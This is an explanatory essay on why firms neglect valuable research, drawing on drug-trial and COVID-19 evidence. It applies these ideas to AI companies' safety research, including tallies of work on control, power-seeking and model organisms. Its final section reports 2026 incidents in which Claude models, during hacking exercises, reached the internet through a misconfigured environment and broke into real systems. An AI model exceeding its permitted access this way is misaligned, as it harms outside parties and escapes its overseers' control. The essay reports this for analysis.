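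The number of companies matters because the company that makes the first discovery keeps all of that discovery's value, while every company has an equal chance at whatever is left. With more competitors, each company has a smaller chance at the later prize, so being first with something matters more. In this example, the break-even point is three companies.

Here the five companies neglect the vaccine even though they know it is the more valuable project. In the coding example, the neglected project was the less valuable one. In both models, a company's neglect is evidence only that the project has a lower expected return for each month of work.

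Bryan and Lemus's other distortion can push companies toward research that is too hard. For example, a team might have to choose between spending one year on a public test of whether AI systems follow instructions and two years on a private training method. The test would be worth $10 million to society, but the company would keep only $1 million because everybody could use it. The training method would be worth $12 million, of which the company would keep $8 million. Society would gain more per year from the test ($10 million versus $6 million), but the company would earn four times as much per year from the training method ($4 million versus $1 million). So a foundation cannot assume that neglected research is always ambitious and long-term, since some of it is easy work that is hard to charge for.

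The two accounts cannot simply be combined. In Bryan and Lemus's model, moving between projects is free and competitors do not duplicate one another's work, so even the planner puts everyone on one project at a time. Hopenhayn and Squintani note that the distortion they describe may disappear under these assumptions. Where the assumptions hold, it is normal for nobody to be working on any project but one, and firms err by taking projects in the wrong order.

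### What a corrector would need to know

Bryan and Lemus conclude that a policy can correct the direction of research only if it takes account of inventions that people could have made but didn't. Suppose five companies are working on a treatment. To judge whether they should be working on a vaccine instead, a government needs to know what a vaccine would be worth, how long it would take to find, and how far each product would reduce the need for the other. It can't learn these things from the companies' results, because nobody is working on a vaccine.

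Patents and ordinary prizes reward whatever people invent, so they do not use this information. Bryan and Lemus say that such policies may fail to correct the direction of research even when they produce the right amount of it. In an earlier abstract of their article, reproduced on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, they went further and said that such policies might leave society worse off than no policy at all. Bryan and colleagues show one way this could happen. A general increase in rewards attracts more companies, which intensifies the race for the easy project.

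This supports both the misaligned-incentives argument and the doubts about non-market funders. The companies may be pursuing the wrong line of research, and the foundation may be unable to tell. It cannot find out by watching the companies, because they respond to quick returns rather than total value.

A funder that wants only to improve matters can work with rougher estimates. In the vaccine example, the vaccine should come first as long as it is worth more than the treatment. A foundation that valued the vaccine at 10 when its true value was 7 would still push in the right direction. It needs more precise figures to decide how much to pay, and it will do harm if it has the ranking backwards.

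Bryan and colleagues suggest some remedies. A government could promise in advance to buy the more valuable product, or subsidize research on it, and both require a judgement about which product that is. Or it could let companies form joint research ventures that competition law might otherwise forbid. Companies that share the rewards have no reason to race one another, so nobody outside has to rank the projects. (This leaves the other distortion alone. A joint venture may still avoid work that it cannot charge for.)

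Starting a rival laboratory could make things worse. In a footnote, Bryan and colleagues warn that competitors add to the racing effect whether or not they seek profit. In the earlier example, two companies were both working on the vaccine. If a charity opens two laboratories to help, there are four competitors, and each company now does better by switching to the treatment. The vaccine was certain to come first, but now does so only one time in three, and the expected total falls from 13 to about 11.7. This calculation ignores the fact that both products arrive sooner. Still, the charity might have done more good by promising to buy the vaccine.

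A handful of AI companies should race less than a crowd would, but how few is few enough depends on the value and difficulty of the projects. Imitation weakens the race by making it less rewarding to be first, and it also shifts companies toward results that are hard to copy. Bryan and colleagues cite research by Moser suggesting that inventors in countries without strong patent protection turned to things they could protect through secrecy, such as Swiss watches. AI companies that rely on secrecy have the same reason to prefer training methods they can keep to themselves. This puts verification at a disadvantage, because a proof that a system obeys its specification is most reassuring when outsiders can check it.

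The assumption that effort moves freely between projects is fairly realistic when they share computing hardware, but it is unrealistic to assume that secretive companies never duplicate their competitors' work.

### Research that pays only later

In *Diversity and Technological Progress*, Acemoglu (2011) argues that firms neglect some research because of when it would pay off. In his main example, road vehicles, nearly all research went into petrol engines until the first decade of this century, although people widely expected a large future market for alternatives. He notes that even if earlier research on alternatives would have paid off, that would not show it was a good bet beforehand, so he does not treat the delay as proof of market failure.

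His simplest model has two periods. A scientist divides her time between improving petrol cars, which sell now, and improving electric cars, which cannot sell until demand changes, as it may in the next period. Before then, someone else may improve on her work and take the market. If that happens, she will still have had one period of sales from her work on petrol cars, but she will earn nothing from her work on electric cars.

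Society still benefits from her work on electric cars if someone overtakes her, because that person starts from what she achieved and makes a better product as a result. A higher chance that someone will build on her work therefore makes it worth more to society but less to her.

The table is based on a 50% chance that demand switches to electric cars, improvements that raise quality by 50%, and a chance of success that grows with the square root of the time she spends. Acemoglu proves that the two columns move in opposite directions in a much wider range of cases.

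| Chance that someone overtakes her | Time she gives to electric cars | Time that would be best for society |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 4% | 13% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 15% |
| 100% | 0% | 16% |

The gap depends on the patent system. A patent stops people from copying an invention but lets them improve on it without paying if the improvement is large enough. Acemoglu accepts that making improvers pay would remove the distortion, but it would also require laser makers to pay royalties to Heisenberg, Einstein and Bohr.

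In the full model, many scientists work on many products, and all the scientists can end up improving what sells now. Acemoglu proves that moving a few of them to alternatives would raise long-run growth if demand switches often enough. This condition is demanding because products must go out of use more often than researchers improve them. His numerical illustration has four switches for every three improvements.

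The condition is so strict partly because neglected technologies in this model make some progress even when nobody works on them. They can fall only so far behind, so once the gap reaches its maximum, each advance in petrol cars also advances electric cars and makes earlier work on electric cars redundant. If better language models make proofs easier to write, verification will likewise improve while companies ignore it, and early grants may achieve little that would not have happened anyway. If AI systems instead become harder to verify as they grow, verification will not catch up in this way, and a delay will do more harm.

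The threat of being overtaken applies to AI, where a new model can displace the last within months. A company has little reason to perfect a safety method for systems that nobody will sell for years if it expects a rival to have a better method by then. But the full model has so many scientists that none expects to make the next improvement to her own invention, whereas a large AI company might well do so. If the inventor in the 90 percent row were a company that made a fifth of the follow-up improvements itself, it would give about 2.4 percent of its time to the alternative. That is roughly ten times as much as the lone scientist would give, but still far short of 15 percent.

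Secrecy gives a company more incentive to do early work on verification, because rivals can't build on hidden work and the company can expect to keep more of the later reward. But the early work is valuable to society because others can build on it.

### Researchers who ignore the incentives

Acemoglu's partial remedy is a diverse group of researchers. Those who are better at working on alternatives, are unusually confident that demand will change, or like unfashionable problems will take up research that a profit-maximizing scientist would skip. In the model, their work can raise growth even if their confidence is misplaced, much as overconfident entrepreneurs can inform everyone else by breaking an informational cascade.

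A company that wants profit would move these people back to the product that sells, and Acemoglu thinks this conflict may justify universities and independent laboratories. The foundation could therefore support capable people with unusual interests and let them choose what to work on. It would still have to recognize capable people, but it would need to know less about inventions nobody has made than if it picked the neglected approach itself.

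Acemoglu's proof covers only a modest increase in diversity. He notes that an extreme increase could send nearly half of all scientists to alternatives, which would not necessarily raise growth, and he allows that a market could produce too much diversity under other mechanisms. In *Distorted Innovation* (2025), he takes a position between trusting the market's direction and trusting the government's. He assumes that competing companies and scientists are best placed to experiment, but holds that systematic forces can distort the direction they take.

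The remedy works only if scientists can act on their own preferences. A researcher at an AI company who believes in verification can read and write proofs on her own, but she needs the company's computers to test them on a large system. If managers assign computing time to the projects with the best commercial prospects, researchers with different preferences may still produce similar research. Outside a company, she would need someone else to pay for the hardware.

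## Evidence from drug research on what firms leave undone

Economic models can show that companies might skip worthwhile research. To find out whether they do, economists have mostly studied the drug industry, which has unusually good records. An American company cannot sell a drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, usually on evidence from clinical trials in patients. Registries list those trials and the patients they enrol, so economists can count what companies attempted as well as what they sold.

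They can also roughly estimate, in years of life, the value of what companies left undone. The charity Blood Cancer United does this by subtracting the life expectancy of people with the disease from that of people without it, according to OncLive (2026), a news site for cancer specialists.

Even good records don't show why a trial is missing. The science may have been hopeless, patients may not have wanted the drug, or the company may have seen no way to be paid. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) found a part of cancer research where these explanations lead to different predictions.

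### Why long trials pay badly

"Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?" (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) reports that the FDA approved eight new lung cancer drugs in the five years before the paper was published, all for patients with the most advanced form of the disease. One of them, Avastin, raised typical survival from 10.3 months to 12.3. The FDA had never approved a drug to prevent lung cancer.

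Budish and colleagues suspected that companies were avoiding long trials. A cancer trial normally has to show that the drug helps patients live longer, which takes much longer to show when the patients are fairly healthy. The researchers compared two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. The trial in men whose cancer had spread to distant organs took 3 years, and the trial in men whose cancer had not spread took 18 years. A private company paid for the short trial, and the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

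The longer a drug's trial takes, the less time the company has to sell the drug under patent. American patents last 20 years from the date of filing, and drug companies file before trials begin because a competitor might otherwise file first. A 3-year trial therefore leaves up to 17 years of protected sales, while an 18-year trial leaves up to 2. A 1984 law gives some companies back half a year for each year of trials, up to five years. Companies may also be more impatient than society, if managers care too much about near-term results.

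Society also prefers quick results, so a company's dislike of long trials is a distortion only if the company's incentive falls faster than society's as trials get longer. Suppose each year of a drug's use counts for 5 percent less than the year before, to allow for waiting and the risk that something better replaces it. In Budish and colleagues' model, the protected years then make up 58 percent of the drug's useful life after a 3-year trial and 10 percent after an 18-year trial. If the company is impatient and counts each year for a further 5 percent less, those figures fall to 36 and 4 percent.

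### Fewer trials for patients who live longer

Budish and colleagues counted cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 in a National Cancer Institute registry.

| How far the cancer had spread | Patients alive after five years | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| To distant organs | about 10% | 11,923 |
| To nearby tissue | about 50% | 10,404 |
| Not beyond where it began | about 70% | 6,083 |

Cancers that had returned after treatment, which are usually deadly, had 17,679 trials. Prevention had about 500.

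Dividing the trial counts by the years of life lost to each stage barely changes the pattern. When Budish and colleagues split the data into 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a 10-percentage-point higher five-year survival rate was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials. They found a similar relationship when they compared stages of the same cancer.

*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, a study concerned with the least developed countries, presents its data as contradicting this pattern. Companies mainly sponsor trials on breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and for three of those even stage III patients have five-year survival rates of 72 percent or more. The challenge is weak because it compares cancers only by organ, and companies have an obvious reason to study common cancers. When Budish and colleagues allowed for the number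 of patients, the pattern became stronger.

The counts alone don't count against the efficient-neglect reply, though. Early-stage cancer could simply be harder to treat with drugs.

### The test with blood cancers

A surrogate endpoint is something doctors can measure early in a trial that predicts whether patients will live longer. For leukaemias and lymphomas, the FDA has long accepted measures based on blood cell counts, so a trial in patients with a mild form of these diseases need not last much longer than one in patients with a deadly form.

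If companies avoid long-lived patients because the science is hopeless or demand is low, they should avoid them in blood cancers too. If they avoid them because the trials are long, the pattern should disappear in blood cancers.

Among blood cancers, the number of trials rises with the survival rate, while among other cancers it falls. After adjusting for the number of patients, the estimates imply that blood cancers and other cancers get about the same number of trials where 10 percent of patients survive five years, but blood cancers get about 3.6 times as many where 70 percent do.

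The deadliest blood cancers attract only as many trials as other cancers that are equally deadly. This is evidence against the objection that blood cancers are just easier to study, because then the deadliest ones should attract more trials too. An objector would have to argue that blood cancers are easier to study only in their milder forms, which is possible but has no obvious reason behind it.

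The extra research also seems to have helped patients. According to the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015), an account of the study for general readers, survival from 1973 to 2003 improved for both deadly and milder blood cancers. For other cancers, it improved mostly for the deadly ones. Wider screening can't explain this difference, because earlier detection of cancers such as breast and prostate inflates the survival figures for the milder group.

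One complication is that surrogate endpoints let researchers learn sooner whether they are on the right track, as well as letting companies get paid sooner. Budish and colleagues recount that Sidney Farber, who discovered chemotherapy in the 1940s, chose to test his idea on leukaemia because he could watch the white blood cell count respond. Some of the extra research on mild blood cancers may therefore be happening because the science is easier. The missing trials in other cancers would still have some value, but part of the remedy would be a better way of measuring progress.

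### Private and public trials

Society also gains from speed, so a planner, too, would run more trials on mild blood cancers. The blood cancer test therefore shows that research responds to delay, but not that companies respond too much. To test whether they do, Budish and colleagues compared private trials with public ones.

When the five-year survival rate is 10 percentage points higher, there are about 8.6 percent fewer public trials and about 13 percent fewer private ones. The private decline is therefore about 50 percent larger than the public one. Budish and colleagues give the difference as about 35 percent because they divide it by the private decline. The registry has about 120 trials with a known sponsor that ran for more than 20 years. Public bodies paid for all of them, apart from a few entries that look like typing errors.

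Drugs to prevent cancer fit the same account. Of the six the FDA had approved, four relied on surrogate endpoints. These included the cervical cancer vaccines, whose trials only had to show that they prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease. The other two relied on publicly financed trials. No company had won approval for a preventive drug by paying for a trial that measured whether participants developed cancer.

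This evidence is weaker than the blood cancer test. About half the trials have no recorded sponsor. Public funders may also be filling gaps that companies leave. If so, their trials show what companies neglect rather than what an ideal funder would choose from scratch. Finally, the comparison depends on public funders being a rough guide to society's interest, which people who doubt non-market funders would reject. They could say that a public trial runs for 20 years because nobody loses money if it continues. Answering them would require separate evidence on how well public funders choose.

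### The value of the missing research

To estimate the harm from the delay, Budish and colleagues asked how much longer patients with other cancers would have lived if their survival had improved as it did for blood cancers. Five-year survival in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, which they convert into 1.07 years of life per patient. For everyone diagnosed with cancer in the United States in 2003, the total is about 890,000 years of life, worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year.

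The range around that figure is wide, from $7 billion to $172 billion. The figure includes the benefit that anyone would get from faster trials, so it does not measure how badly companies choose. Even a funder concerned only with the public good would have left some of those years unsaved if it faced the same delays. Williams (2019), in *What inventions are we missing?*, adds that the estimates do not directly measure the effect of patents. The delay might discourage companies because patents expire or because managers are impatient, and the data cannot separate the two.

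That uncertainty matters less to a funder than it might seem, because a good surrogate endpoint helps in either case. Budish and colleagues point to the Framingham Heart Study, a federally funded project that followed people for decades and identified high blood pressure and cholesterol as major risks for heart disease. Companies could then test heart drugs by whether they lowered those measures. No single company had much reason to pay for such a study, since all its competitors would have benefited.

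A bad surrogate does harm, however. Men with more advanced prostate cancer tend to have more of a certain protein in their blood, but the protein doesn't drive the disease. Companies would have a reason to develop a drug that lowered the protein, even though the drug might not help patients live longer.

### The COVID-19 race

Cancer research shows the effect of delay. Bryan and colleagues measured two other causes of neglect, low appropriability and racing, by studying the COVID-19 projects that companies started before early June 2020, when large government subsidies for vaccines were only beginning. Of the 347 projects, 81 were vaccines and the rest were other drugs.

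Vaccines made up 46 percent of projects before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March, and 19 percent of those that followed, when companies were joining about six times as fast. Many newcomers had never worked on vaccines, but experienced companies shifted as well. Among those that entered before the declaration, 76 percent chose a vaccine, against 51 percent afterwards. (With only 80 projects from experienced companies, the statistical support for that shift is modest.)

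Bryan and colleagues then built a model in which companies arrive one after another and each commits to a vaccine or another drug, knowing that more competitors will follow. They inferred from companies' choices that a successful vaccine was worth about 40 times as much as a successful treatment, with a wide margin of error. Next, they asked how a planner would have assigned the same 347 projects.

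Their main result is that the planner puts 74 percent more companies on vaccines than the model's market does, about 140 instead of 81. Vaccines' share of all projects rises from 23 percent to 40 percent.

They also report that 10.2 percent of the gap remains even if companies earn the full social value of what they invent. In that case, about 134 companies choose vaccines, six fewer than the planner's 140. So racing explains about six of the 60 missing vaccine projects, and low appropriability explains the other 54. The 10.2 percent is a share of those 60 projects, and the remaining shortage is about 4 percent of the planner's 140.

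In the model, low appropriability pushes companies away from vaccines even though they keep the same fraction of the value of either product. Companies without vaccine experience must spend more to work on vaccines, and that extra cost stays the same when the reward shrinks. A company that keeps little of the value therefore cares more about choosing the cheaper project.

The 74 percent depends heavily on an assumption Bryan and colleagues took from other work, that inventions are worth 2.7 times as much to society as to the company. That ratio is a rough estimate based on how incomes vary among American buyers. If the two values were equal, the planner would move fewer than one company. Their result is best read as the size of the gap if drug companies keep a bit over a third of the value they create.

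Racing could also have mattered more than the six projects suggest. In the model, if companies earned the full social value of their work and expected new competitors to keep arriving slowly, 166 of them would work on vaccines, which is too many. That number falls to 108 if they all expected the rush that came after March. Many of the best vaccine developers had committed before they knew how crowded the field would be. When Bryan and colleagues compared new drugs with existing drugs put to a new use, the gap was smaller, at 28 projects, and racing explained 34 percent of it.

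None of this evidence tests whether companies judge the science well. Bryan and colleagues assume they do, because they infer a vaccine's value from companies' choices. Their model is more useful for comparing remedies. In it, subsidizing vaccine research would have corrected the balance for a little over a third of the cost of a large enough prize for the first vaccine.

### Drugs that companies found too risky

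In the COVID-19 model and in the cancer study's patent argument, companies skip research because it would not pay them enough. *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, by Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, presents evidence that companies also skip research that would benefit their own shareholders.

One study measured how new a drug candidate is by comparing its chemical structure with that of every earlier candidate. More than 15 percent of candidates share over 80 percent of their structure with an earlier one. The cholesterol drugs Mevacor and Zocor, for example, overlap by 82 percent.

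Among drug candidates for the same disease that started in the same quarter, those with structures one standard deviation more novel are 24 percent less likely to win FDA approval. But the key patents on the more novel drugs are worth about 10 percent more, judged by how much they add to the company's stock market value. Investors set that value early, knowing that the drug may fail and that development will be expensive, so on this measure the novel drugs are the better investment even after allowing for the failures.

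A defender of the companies could say that good novel ideas are scarce and that companies had already taken them all. To test this, Krieger and colleagues studied companies that unexpectedly became richer. Medicare Part D, which expanded drug coverage for elderly Americans, raised the profits of companies whose drugs for the elderly still had years of protection left. The researchers compared companies that sold the same share of their drugs to the elderly and had the same average protection remaining, but differed in whether their drugs for the elderly were the ones with long protection left.

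Companies with larger gains developed more novel candidates but hardly any additional close copies. Each 1 percent increase in research spending came with a 1 to 1.6 percent increase in the number of novel candidates and an increase of at most 0.3 percent in the number of close copies. The additional drugs were more valuable on average, so the companies were not resorting to poor candidates.

The companies were also not just following demand from elderly patients, because the new candidates included drugs for children and young adults. The science had not changed, but the companies could now better survive a failure. Krieger and colleagues conclude that companies avoid risky projects because a run of failures could force them to raise money from outside investors on bad terms. Companies with low cash reserves responded strongly to the windfall, while those that already had plenty of cash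 did not respond.

This supports Arrow's point that companies unwilling to bear risk will discriminate against risky research. It also means that the Bayes factor for a company's refusal depends partly on the company's finances. When a company short of cash turns down a long shot, its refusal may reflect its finances more than the idea's merits, so a rich company's refusal is better evidence against the idea.

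*Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, a later working paper by Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2023), reports that novel candidates generate more knowledge spillovers than incremental ones, which is a further reason to value novelty. When competitors do the learning, the company that took the risk gets even less of the benefit. Three of the four researchers also wrote the earlier paper, so this extends their work rather than independently confirming it.

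### What carries over to AI

An AI company can release a system without an approval trial, so it doesn't lose patent life waiting for one to finish. Lost patent life is the easiest cause of neglect to calculate in the cancer study, and it is absent here. Impatience still applies, but nobody knows how much of the cancer result it explains, so the foundation cannot apply a figure from cancer research to formal verification.

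The effect of quick measurement should carry over better. A company can find out in days whether a coding assistant writes better code. It may take years to find out whether verification prevents accidents in systems that don't exist yet, even if the approach is sound. Someone can check a proof at once, but it shows only that the system meets its specification. If the specification leaves out what people care about, the proof is misleading in the same way as the blood test for prostate cancer. The foundation might get more from funding research to find early measures that predict safe behaviour, as the Framingham study did for heart disease, than from funding another project that nobody can evaluate.

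The split between racing and low appropriability in the COVID-19 study probably doesn't apply to large AI companies. It describes hundreds of companies that each commit to one project, whereas a large AI company can run several and move its hardware among them. The role of cost is more general. If verification needs specialists whom AI companies don't employ, low appropriability will discourage them from it more than from work their existing staff can do.

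The risk argument applies more to a company that must keep raising money from investors, because it has a reason to avoid approaches that would probably fail, even when they are good bets. A company that lives on its own profits and has money to spare resembles the drug companies that ignored the windfall, so its refusal to pursue an approach is stronger evidence against that approach.

The biggest difference between drug companies and AI companies is that federal rules require drug companies to report their trials, so they cannot develop a drug in secret. An AI company can try formal verification for a year and give up without telling anyone.

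## What AI companies research and what they leave out

No registry records what research AI companies attempt, so people usually estimate it by counting the companies' published papers. These counts show that companies concentrate on some approaches and publish almost nothing on others, such as formal verification.

### Company papers before the chatbot boom

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) analysed AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before peer review. The data end in August 2020, so the findings describe an earlier industry. Klinger and colleagues used software to sort the papers into about 550 topics by which words occurred together in their summaries. They then measured the papers' diversity. Most of their measures are higher when papers spread evenly over many topics and when those topics have little in common. Diversity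 rose quickly after 2012, as deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large datasets) became popular, and levelled out from about 2017.

One study repeatedly drew 1,000 papers from companies and 1,000 from everybody else, and found that the company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies wrote relatively more about recommendation systems, advertising and getting the most out of graphics chips, while universities wrote relatively more about medical scans, epidemics, and law and ethics.

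The difference is less certain between individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues looked at 188 organisations that published many AI papers and made 18 estimates of how much narrower the companies' research was, adjusting for how much each organisation published. Companies were narrower in 15 of the estimates, but only five of those were statistically significant. Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft. Those universities had no AI products to sell, so profit cannot directly explain their narrowness, though they collaborate heavily with companies.

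Company papers also had more influence, averaging 26 citations against 14 for other papers. The gap was still about twofold after adjusting for topic and year. It could reflect good research taste, but it could equally reflect the companies' famous names and greater computing power.

Klinger and colleagues value diversity in AI research because deep learning has weaknesses that some other method might not share. But they acknowledge that some of the diversity in universities may come from inertia, or from a lack of the skills and hardware that newer methods need. A department that still works on an unfashionable optimisation method may be preserving something valuable, or it may just not have switched to a newer one, and the topic counts would be the same in both cases.

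### Safety papers by approach

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, came closer to the foundation's question. They collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each under the approach it fitted best. The count of 80 comes from a corrected version, as the original omitted some papers because of a coding error. They also asked what each approach would do for a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

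| Approach | Papers | What a company stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: training on people's judgements of a model's answers | 31 | More helpful chatbots and fewer offensive replies |
| Mechanistic interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | 19 | Attracts technical staff and may lead to better models; could help meet rules on explaining decisions, or hasten them |
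| Robustness: behaving well on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Opens high-stakes markets and prevents embarrassing failures |
| Safety evaluations: testing for dangerous abilities | 9 | Satisfies regulators, and lets the company shape the tests |
| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | May make AI agents less capable |
| Honesty | 3 | More reliable products, though some methods are far from use |
| Safety by design: building AI that is safe from the start | 2 | No near-term benefit, and the resulting systems may be less capable |
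| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with privacy law and prevents damaging leaks |
| Model organisms: building misbehaving models to study | 1 | May alarm the public, invite regulation and provide evidence of negligence |
| Multi-agent safety: risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | Useful as agents spread, but blame for failures is hard to assign |
| Control: limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do | 0 | Might make such models usable, but implies that the company's own models have bad intentions |

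The safety by design category covers formal verification, mathematical theories of agency, and AI modelled on the human brain. One of its two papers is about how to recognise an agent mathematically, so at most one paper in 80 was about proving that a system will behave as intended.

The four most studied approaches all offer companies something, which fits the misaligned-incentives argument. The fit is looser among the less studied approaches. Honesty and unlearning suit the companies' interests fairly well but had few papers, while interpretability had 19 despite offering only indirect benefits. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its history and values may explain them better than commercial incentives do. They judged the incentives qualitatively. Somebody who already knows which approaches are popular can usually find a commercial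 reason for their popularity, so the researchers' account would be more convincing if they had used it to predict the paper counts in advance.

They expected companies to do more on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning, depending in some cases on technical results. They expected little change in the incentives for model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, and thought research in these areas might progress slowly without outside money.

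That would matter to the foundation only if the approaches are promising, which Delaney and colleagues did not assess. They warn against using their map alone to decide what to fund. Human feedback makes products better, but it is also among the few safety techniques that demonstrably improve today's systems, so the efficient-neglect reply predicts the top row of the table as well as the commercial explanation does.

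The most telling evidence against the mathematical theories of agency comes from outside the companies. Delaney and colleagues note that MIRI, long a leading proponent of these theories, has moved away from them because it had grown pessimistic about getting significant results in time. MIRI is funded by donations and had every reason to want the approach to succeed, so its change of mind counts for more than the lack of published work from three companies that never had much to gain from it. Proofs of safety, by contrast, had funding even though companies published little on them. A British government agency had committed £59 million to them by the time of the study.

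Categories this broad also hide differences. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to concentrate on forms of human feedback that already work. They expect less work on debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, because it would take longer to become useful. A foundation could therefore find neglected work even in the most popular category. It might also have good reason to fund safety evaluations even if companies produce many, since a company may prefer tests that its own models will pass.

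### Published work that the count missed

In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), which shared the study on the forum LessWrong, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that the data missed about half of his team's output. He listed three papers and two substantial blog posts, plus two more papers that would qualify under a looser definition. One of the study's researchers replied that most of the papers had no search keyword in their titles and no link on the company's website, and that adding them by hand would treat the companies inconsistently. Conmy also said that two papers were mislabelled, but he had looked at a preliminary list that the researchers later corrected by hand.

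Adding all seven items would raise interpretability from 24 percent of the total to 30 percent and leave the order of the approaches unchanged. The counts of zero are less reliable. If the search had an even chance of missing any given paper, it would find none of the papers for an approach with three company papers one time in eight.

Delaney and colleagues think their count of zero papers on multi-agent safety is too low. Google DeepMind has a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and it had developed a set of tests of how AI systems cooperate. The search missed relevant papers because of their titles, their first authors or missing links.

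The zero for control has a different explanation, which is that the approach was new. Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper, from any organisation, that presented itself as being about control. In 2024 nobody could tell from a count whether companies had ignored the idea or had barely had time to read about it.

Stein-Perlman's own objection was that paper counts measure research quality very badly. A result that changes how companies train their models counts the same as a minor variation on an old technique.

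### Research on AI systems in use

Delaney and colleagues considered only research on developing safe systems. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, also asked who studies AI systems once the public is using them. They collected papers on generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) written at five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They divided credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors, and searched titles and summaries for words such as "misinformation", "clinician" and "copyright".

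By this measure, only 4 percent of company papers dealt with high-risk uses and harms, a share that Strauss and colleagues call severe neglect. They argue that companies have reasons to avoid studying these topics, since detailed records of how people use their products may reveal bias or manipulation that could lead to lawsuits.

But the universities' share was only 6 percent. Academics don't sell chatbots, so they don't fear lawsuits over them, and commercial incentives can't be the only reason so few people study these harms. Strauss and colleagues also blame outsiders' lack of access to data. Another cause they give is a preoccupation with catastrophic risks from advanced AI, which they think spread from companies to universities. If that is right, some of the neglect comes from researchers' beliefs about what matters and may have nothing to do with profit. Overall, safety and reliability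 made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'.

The topics are more revealing than the total. Dividing their counts by each group's output shows how the emphasis differs.

| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Company share relative to university share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 24 | 28 | 2.0 |
| Flattery, persuasion and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 | 0.9 |
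| Medical uses | 9 | 53 | 0.4 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 0.4 |

Companies gave twice as much attention as universities to errors that make a product worse for its buyer, and less than half as much to misinformation, which mostly harms other people. Low appropriability, meaning that a company can't capture much of the benefit of its research, should produce this pattern. But there were so few company papers that a handful more or fewer would change the ratios considerably. Universities may study medicine simply because many have hospitals. A keyword search also misses relevant papers that use other words.

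For a foundation, the shortage of data may matter more than the shortage of papers. Paying academics to study how people use chatbots will achieve little if the companies don't share their records. Strauss and colleagues therefore want approved researchers to have access to those records, and companies that provide access to have legal protection.

### What specialists would fund

A survey helps with the question of promise that the paper counts leave open. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on a scale from 1 to 5. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. (That happens to be the price of the verification project.)

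Their list of the 15 most promising areas was meant to include only those averaging at least 4 on both scales, but two averaged below 4 on tractability. The companies' involvement in the other 13 varies, as these five show.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Signs of company work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting what larger models will be able to do | 5.00 | 4.25 | Anthropic has published on it |
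| Testing whether models help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | Leading companies research tests of dangerous abilities |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | Anthropic and OpenAI announced new tools in 2026 |
| Testing groups of interacting agents | 4.43 | 4.14 | No papers in the 2024 count, but some at Google DeepMind |
| Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | No papers in the 2024 count; Google DeepMind endorsed the approach in 2025 |

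Specialists thought well of both approaches for which Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers. They also gave high marks to work that companies already do, including tests of dangerous abilities, which O'Brien and colleagues still consider underfunded. A foundation that looked only for approaches companies ignore would therefore miss much of the most highly rated work.

The ratings are weak evidence. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and they rated at most about ten areas each on average. The highest importance score is based on ratings from three people. O'Brien and colleagues mainly recruited people who had written well-known papers in each area and asked them to rate the areas they knew best, so many were probably judging their own field. Nearly all respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable.

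Redwood Research, a non-profit funded by donations, developed control, and a leading company endorsed it soon afterwards. Delaney and colleagues had predicted that companies would take up control if outsiders showed that it was promising. The endorsement suggests that companies do respond to scientific promise, as defenders of the efficient-neglect reply maintain, although donors had to pay for the work that demonstrated it.

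The specialists also named work that they considered important but too big for $10 million. The gap between the two ratings was largest for access control, which restricts who and what can reach an AI system. A company can tighten access to its own systems far more easily than a foundation can pay an outsider to do it.

### Staff and research moved after the 2026 incidents

The series of incidents that AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 is the closest parallel in AI to Medicare's new drug coverage, which changed drug companies' finances but not the science. If AI companies put more effort into safety when accidents became more damaging to them, and nobody had learned anything new about the research, then they had neglected safety partly for commercial reasons.

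Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were taking part in hacking exercises, and a misconfigured test environment gave them access to the internet. OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure of its own shortly before.

The companies' incentives changed. U.S. Rep. Casar's office sent Anthropic a second letter demanding fuller answers. In SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, a lawyer warns AI companies that victims of such attacks could lead to criminal prosecutions.

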